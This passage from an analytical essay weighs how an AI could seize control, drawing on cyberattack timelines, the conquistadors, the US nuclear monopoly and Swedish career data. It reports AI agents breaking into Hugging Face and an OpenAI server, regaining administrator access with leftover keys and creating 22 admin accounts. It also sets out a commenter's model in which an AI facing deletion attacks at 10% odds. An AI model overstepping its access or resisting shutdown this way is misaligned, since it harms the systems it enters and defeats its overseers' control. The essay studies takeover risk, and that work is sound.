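| Repairing | Drafting, testing and installing patches | When to interrupt normal work, and what risk to accept |

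People can make some of these decisions in advance. A hospital could decide that any account that tries to export 1,000 patient records loses access until someone phones its owner. A committee might still take a month to decide this, but that wouldn't delay the response to an attack. Disconnecting a machine automatically is harder to justify when a ward depends on it.

Preparation also makes it easier to carry out a decision. In a VentureBeat survey of 89 organisations that use or are testing AI agents, those that gave each agent its own identity were almost twice as likely to say they could cancel its access within minutes. When several agents share a password, cancelling it can stop all of them, along with any staff who use it. OpenAI's agents had shared credentials before the attack.

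### Weeks to install a patch

Fixing a flaw usually takes much longer than stopping a single attack. According to iXBT, the telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations in 2026 took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier.

Attackers can be much quicker. When somebody publishes working code that exploits a flaw, attackers usually start using it within two days. This happened in 88% of the cases CrowdStrike counted between January and June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Another study gives an average of 44 days in 2025, down from 115 in 2024, but it starts counting when the flaw becomes public, which can be long before anyone publishes code that exploits it.

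Suppose an attack becomes available on day 0, attackers start using it on day 2 and a hospital installs the patch on day 43. The hospital is exposed for 41 days. If AI let attackers start immediately, the exposure would rise by about 5%, to 43 days. If the hospital halved its patching time, the exposure would fall to less than 20 days. The numbers come from different samples, so they don't measure any real hospital's risk, but they show why more speed may now add little for attackers who exploit known flaws.

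Before installing a patch, someone has to find every affected machine, check that the patch doesn't break anything, and choose a time to restart systems that people are using. AI could help with the first two. In June 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, including some that attackers can exploit automatically. A deadline like that puts pressure on managers to approve restarts quickly, which they can do in minutes if they have to.

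### The attacks nobody sees

Investigators found several of these campaigns because the attackers were careless. The firewall attacker left plans, passwords and victims' data on a server that anyone could open. CrowdStrike also found AI agents' files in open folders. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's activity because the group used Claude, but an AI company can't see what someone does with an open-weight model on their own hardware.

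Known cases may make attackers look less skilled than they are. Suppose there are 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones, and investigators find 90 of the careless attackers and 10 of the careful ones. Then 90% of the known attackers are careless, although only half of all attackers are.

Selective publicity, on the other hand, can make AI-driven attacks look more successful than they usually are. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) says it publishes the most notable cases and that these aren't typical. Failed attacks are rarely reported separately, so we don't know how many AI-driven attempts failed early. Anthropic also says that, apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved its most capable models. Better models might make attackers more effective without making them any faster.

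These cases also can't show whether harm grew disproportionately with speed, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done with the same tools at human speed. Without AI, the firewall attacker would have been slower, but it would also have lacked the skill to write its tools.

### Access is not control

None of the attackers came close to controlling all the organisations they entered. The six hundred firewalls were spread across 55 countries, about 11 per country, and some belonged to the same organisation. An owner who discovers the intruder can change the password or unplug the device. The Argentine attackers could do serious harm by stealing medical records, but a copy of a patient's file doesn't let them decide how a hospital treats anyone.

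To keep control, an attacker needs access that survives the clean-up. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI had more trouble within its own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. OpenAI's staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding part of the network.

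OpenAI could also stop the agents because they were running on its computers, while Hugging Face could only lock them out. If the agents had been running on a criminal's computers, they could have started looking for another way in.

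## What history and human careers suggest

No AI has yet taken control of a country, so people often cite cases of humans dominating other animals or each other when they debate whether an AI could. When humans dominated other humans, both sides thought at about the same speed, so those cases are better evidence about skill, knowledge and allies than about the speed factor, k.

### People and chimpanzees

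A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. There are eight billion people and at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people do with their forests. This suggests that a fairly small difference in brains can lead to an enormous difference in power, and that a machine with a similar advantage could decide what happens to us.

The timing fits this argument poorly. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for almost all of that time people lived in small groups that posed little threat to chimpanzees. There were probably only a few million people when farming began, about 12,000 years ago. Most of the growth in human power has come since then, in the last 4% of our history, while individual brains changed little.

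The usual explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds a little. An individual without the right culture can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian desert after running out of supplies. The Yandruwandha people lived there on fish and nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers ate nardoo too, but they hadn't learned the whole method the Yandruwandha had inherited, and they couldn't work it out in a few weeks.

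Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from someone else's example. Individual ability still matters, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home picks up very little of the human culture around it.

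A fast learner could shorten some parts of this process. Educating a person takes about twenty years, while copying an AI takes minutes. Coming up with ideas to test would also be quicker, but testing them often wouldn't be. If a better strain of wheat takes 100 generations of selection, then at one harvest a year it takes a century, however fast the breeder thinks. Plant breeders can now grow about six generations a year under lamps, which would cut the century to about 17 years.

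An AI trained on human writing also starts with much of our culture in its weights. This gives it an advantage over any one person, but humanity as a whole has that culture too. While chimpanzees can't copy a rifle, people can study and copy an AI's inventions if they find out about them. To have the kind of power over us that we have over chimpanzees, an AI would have to make discoveries much faster than people and their other AI systems could match them.

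### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s look more like a takeover by a small group. In an essay about three of them, Kokotajlo argues that a force with very few resources and only a moderate advantage can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly.

| Commander | Own soldiers | Target | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | Aztec empire | Tens of thousands of local allies, smallpox |
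| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Inca empire | Civil war, an epidemic, allied Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, better ships, support from home |

Better weapons explain part of this, but the Spanish had nothing like modern guns. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, says that their firearms took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

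Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro probably knew how Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage, and he did much the same to the Inca emperor. The Incas had never dealt with anyone like him. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI might get a similar advantage by studying records of past conflicts, although the Spanish also learned by taking part in them.

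Kokotajlo is not a historian and relied on Wikipedia for the essay, though he read several history books before giving the talk and didn't change his mind. The numbers are also uncertain. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war, and they also had reason to exaggerate how many enemies they had beaten. Kokotajlo says the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 people, but some historians put the number nearer 50,000.

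His figures for the final siege are 80,000 to 200,000 native allies on Cortés's side against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The ranges overlap so much that we can't tell which army was larger. Spaniards made up about 1% of the attackers. The fighting was mainly between large native armies, so it is misleading to describe it as 500 men against an empire of millions.

### Disease, luck and allies

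Many readers of the essay objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish won. In Peru an epidemic was already under way when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox seems to have reached the capital only after Cortés fled the city in July 1520, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos that the Spanish could exploit. It probably did more to make Spanish rule last than to bring about the conquests, since the native population kept falling while settlers kept arriving.

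He points out that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque had the smaller aim of holding ports and controlling trade, and he only partly achieved it. In 1513 he failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, so he couldn't close that route to rival merchants.

Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes. He says he expected to find a third case like those of Cortés and Pizarro, and found Albuquerque by looking for one. This is a weak test, because someone who searches for successful conquerors will find them. A fair count would include the failures, and he says in the talk that perhaps six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida. Four of them eventually reached Mexico City. Narváez's men had much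 the same weapons and training as Cortés's, but found no rich, divided empire to exploit.

In the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide to Bostrom, one commenter objects that local rebels joined the Spanish "in droves", mistakenly expecting to keep an advantage afterwards. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could recruit allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need its own army, but it leaves open how the AI would come to rule its allies after the war.

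Mexico offers only a partial explanation. A commenter under the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall, says that the native peoples were already hostile to each other and looking for allies, so they were using the Spanish too. The Spanish at first left most local rulers in place and worked through them, and took a very long time to establish direct control. Settlers from Spain gradually shifted the balance. An AI could add copies of itself much faster than Spain could send settlers, if it could get the computers to run them.

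### How small advantages compound

Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process in which each victory attracts allies for the next battle. This can make a small advantage matter far more than its size suggests. Suppose a commander starts with 1,000 soldiers, and each campaign multiplies the army by r once new allies have joined and others have died or deserted. After n campaigns the army has

1,000 × rⁿ

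soldiers. The values of r below are invented to show the pattern.

| Growth per campaign, r | Soldiers after ten campaigns |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 |
| 1.5 | 57,665 |

Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1, an increase of 22%, makes the final army more than seven times as large and turns a shrinking force into a growing one. Faster thinking could raise r if it let an AI negotiate with every possible ally at once, or exploit a quarrel between its enemies before they made up. Faster thinking would do less to shorten each campaign, because the allies would still have to agree among themselves, gather troops and travel.

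Growth like this stops when there are no more allies to win over, and it can reverse when the remaining opponents unite. The Aztecs' enemies had no earlier Spanish conquest of Mexico to learn from. People today have read about Cortés, and they may also have their own AI advisers. An AI that offered to help one faction would therefore face more suspicion, though a faction losing a war might accept the help anyway.

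### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It didn't use this lead to take control of the world, either because it couldn't have won the necessary war without unacceptable losses or because it could have but chose not to. The difference matters because a hostile actor might not show the same restraint, but would still face any practical limits.

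*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how US military planners expected to begin any war with a rapid atomic attack on Soviet industry. The 1949 Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without much weakening the population's will. It warned that the attack might even unite people behind their government. Other studies concluded that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe.

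The United States also had very few bombs for most of this period, with about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Making the plutonium and uranium for them took large factories. Better thinking helped, since designs tested in 1948 used this material more efficiently, but they still needed it. By the time the stockpile was large, the monopoly was nearly over.

Some people did want to use America's nuclear lead. Pimpale, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, calls the early Cold War a close analogue of being first to build superintelligence. Both sides knew that the American advantage was temporary, and several senior officers argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it became a serious nuclear threat.

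Gentile shows that the idea had support at high levels. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States prepare to strike first, before an enemy could inflict significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to the White House with the paragraphs on striking first bracketed for the president's attention. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

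Preventive war never became official policy. President Harry Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace. When General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the Air Force removed him. President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, objected to the expected number of deaths. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he said, as quoted by Pimpale.

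A leader can also use a temporary advantage to make threats. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that the United States could use its nuclear monopoly to pressure the Soviet Union into accepting world government or international control of atomic energy, according to Perkins (1994). Truman expected the bomb to bring political advantages, but American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* says he didn't foresee how strongly Stalin would react to its use on Japan, which Stalin saw as an action against the Soviet Union. Threats from a hostile AI could similarly give its targets a reason to work faster on their own defences.

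Restraint can't be the whole explanation, because there is strong evidence that the United States couldn't have taken over the world. A president with no scruples would still have had trouble occupying the Soviet Union, even with a few dozen atomic bombs. But restraint probably did prevent an attack that could have killed millions of people without giving anyone control of the world.

A commenter on KatjaGrace's guide suggests that an AI might accept a gamble that the United States would refuse. Suppose an attack leads to either world domination, with a value of 1, or destruction, with a value of 0, and carrying on without attacking has a value of w. An actor that cares only about its expected result attacks when its chance of winning is greater than w. For a rich, safe country, w might be 0.9, so it would need a better than 90% chance of winning. An AI that expected its developers to delete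 it might have a w of 0.05 and attack with a 10% chance. An AI whose position was steadily improving would have a higher w, so it would have a reason to wait.

### What ability does for human careers

If cleverer people usually ended up with much more power, that would support the idea that a cleverer machine would too. Sweden has unusually good data on this, because its military tested nearly all men at about age 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results of 1.3 million men with their later jobs. About 26,000 of these men ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010.

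The tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The psychologist's rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the test scores did. Height also predicted it.

The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 5% for cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating and height combined. But for every large-company chief executive, more than 100 men in corporate management had a better combination of the three than the median one and didn't run a large company during those seven years. The median large-company chief executive was also in the top 0.1% for income, and the three traits explained only about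 a tenth of his extra pay.

Other studies find a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) found that Swedish politicians had higher ability on average than the people they represented and their own siblings. *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) followed Americans born around 1960. It found that each additional IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year, but it found no clear link between IQ and wealth after accounting for other differences between people.

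Ability therefore helps people get ahead, but it leaves most of the differences in power and money unexplained. Some of the most able people may not want power. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many highly able people think a chief executive's pay isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty. If so, the data may understate what these people could achieve if they sought power, as a hostile AI that wanted power would.

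A small advantage in ability can also bring large gains to someone who leads a growing organisation. A commenter under Kokotajlo's talk points out that the richest people are good enough to stay at the top of an organisation that can grow to the size of the world economy, but aren't a million times cleverer or harder-working than average. An AI might benefit similarly, for example by running a successful company, without being vastly more capable than its human competitors.

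People differ too little in ability to show what a much larger gap would do. In the earlier hospital example, an attacker had to think eight times as fast as a person to beat the defenders. If human attackers differ in speed by at most 25%, they all fail, and a study of them would find that speed made no difference. The Swedish scale has a related limitation because its highest score covers the entire top 4% of men. Data on people therefore can't rule out that a larger gap in ability would bring more power, though these limitations don't show that it would.

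### Hawking's cat and the emus

An intelligent being can fail to control a much simpler one. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can't use physical force, and however well he understands cats, he can't talk this one into it. Einstein could have used force but might still have failed. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server, having no body, would also have to rely on persuasion, and that it might understand us no better than we understand cats.

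The example of Hawking and his cat is fair about physical action, since understanding something doesn't give you a way to move it. But Hawking could have asked an assistant to put the cat in its carrier, and a vet could easily have sedated it. People also decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. And people are easier to persuade than cats. Language models learn from human writing, and in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues they changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did.

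Cegłowski's larger example is Australia's 1932 attempt to kill emus that were damaging farms. In his comic version, army units with machine guns on trucks lose to birds that scatter and avoid open battle. The real force was a major and two soldiers with two machine guns, facing about 20,000 emus, so its failure is weak evidence of what a determined country could have done. The government later paid farmers a bounty for each dead emu, and they claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The emus survived as a species, but they couldn't stop people from trying a different method.

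Cegłowski also describes a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing computer games, to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition. An AI might likewise do very little with its abilities, which is a reason to think hostile AIs may be less common than some people fear. However, OpenAI's agents kept working even on exercises that were impossible to solve.

Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) repeated Cegłowski's complaint that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". The complaint was reasonable in 2016 and still applies to claims about minds far beyond any that exist, but researchers can now test hacking and persuasion directly. A month after the article appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
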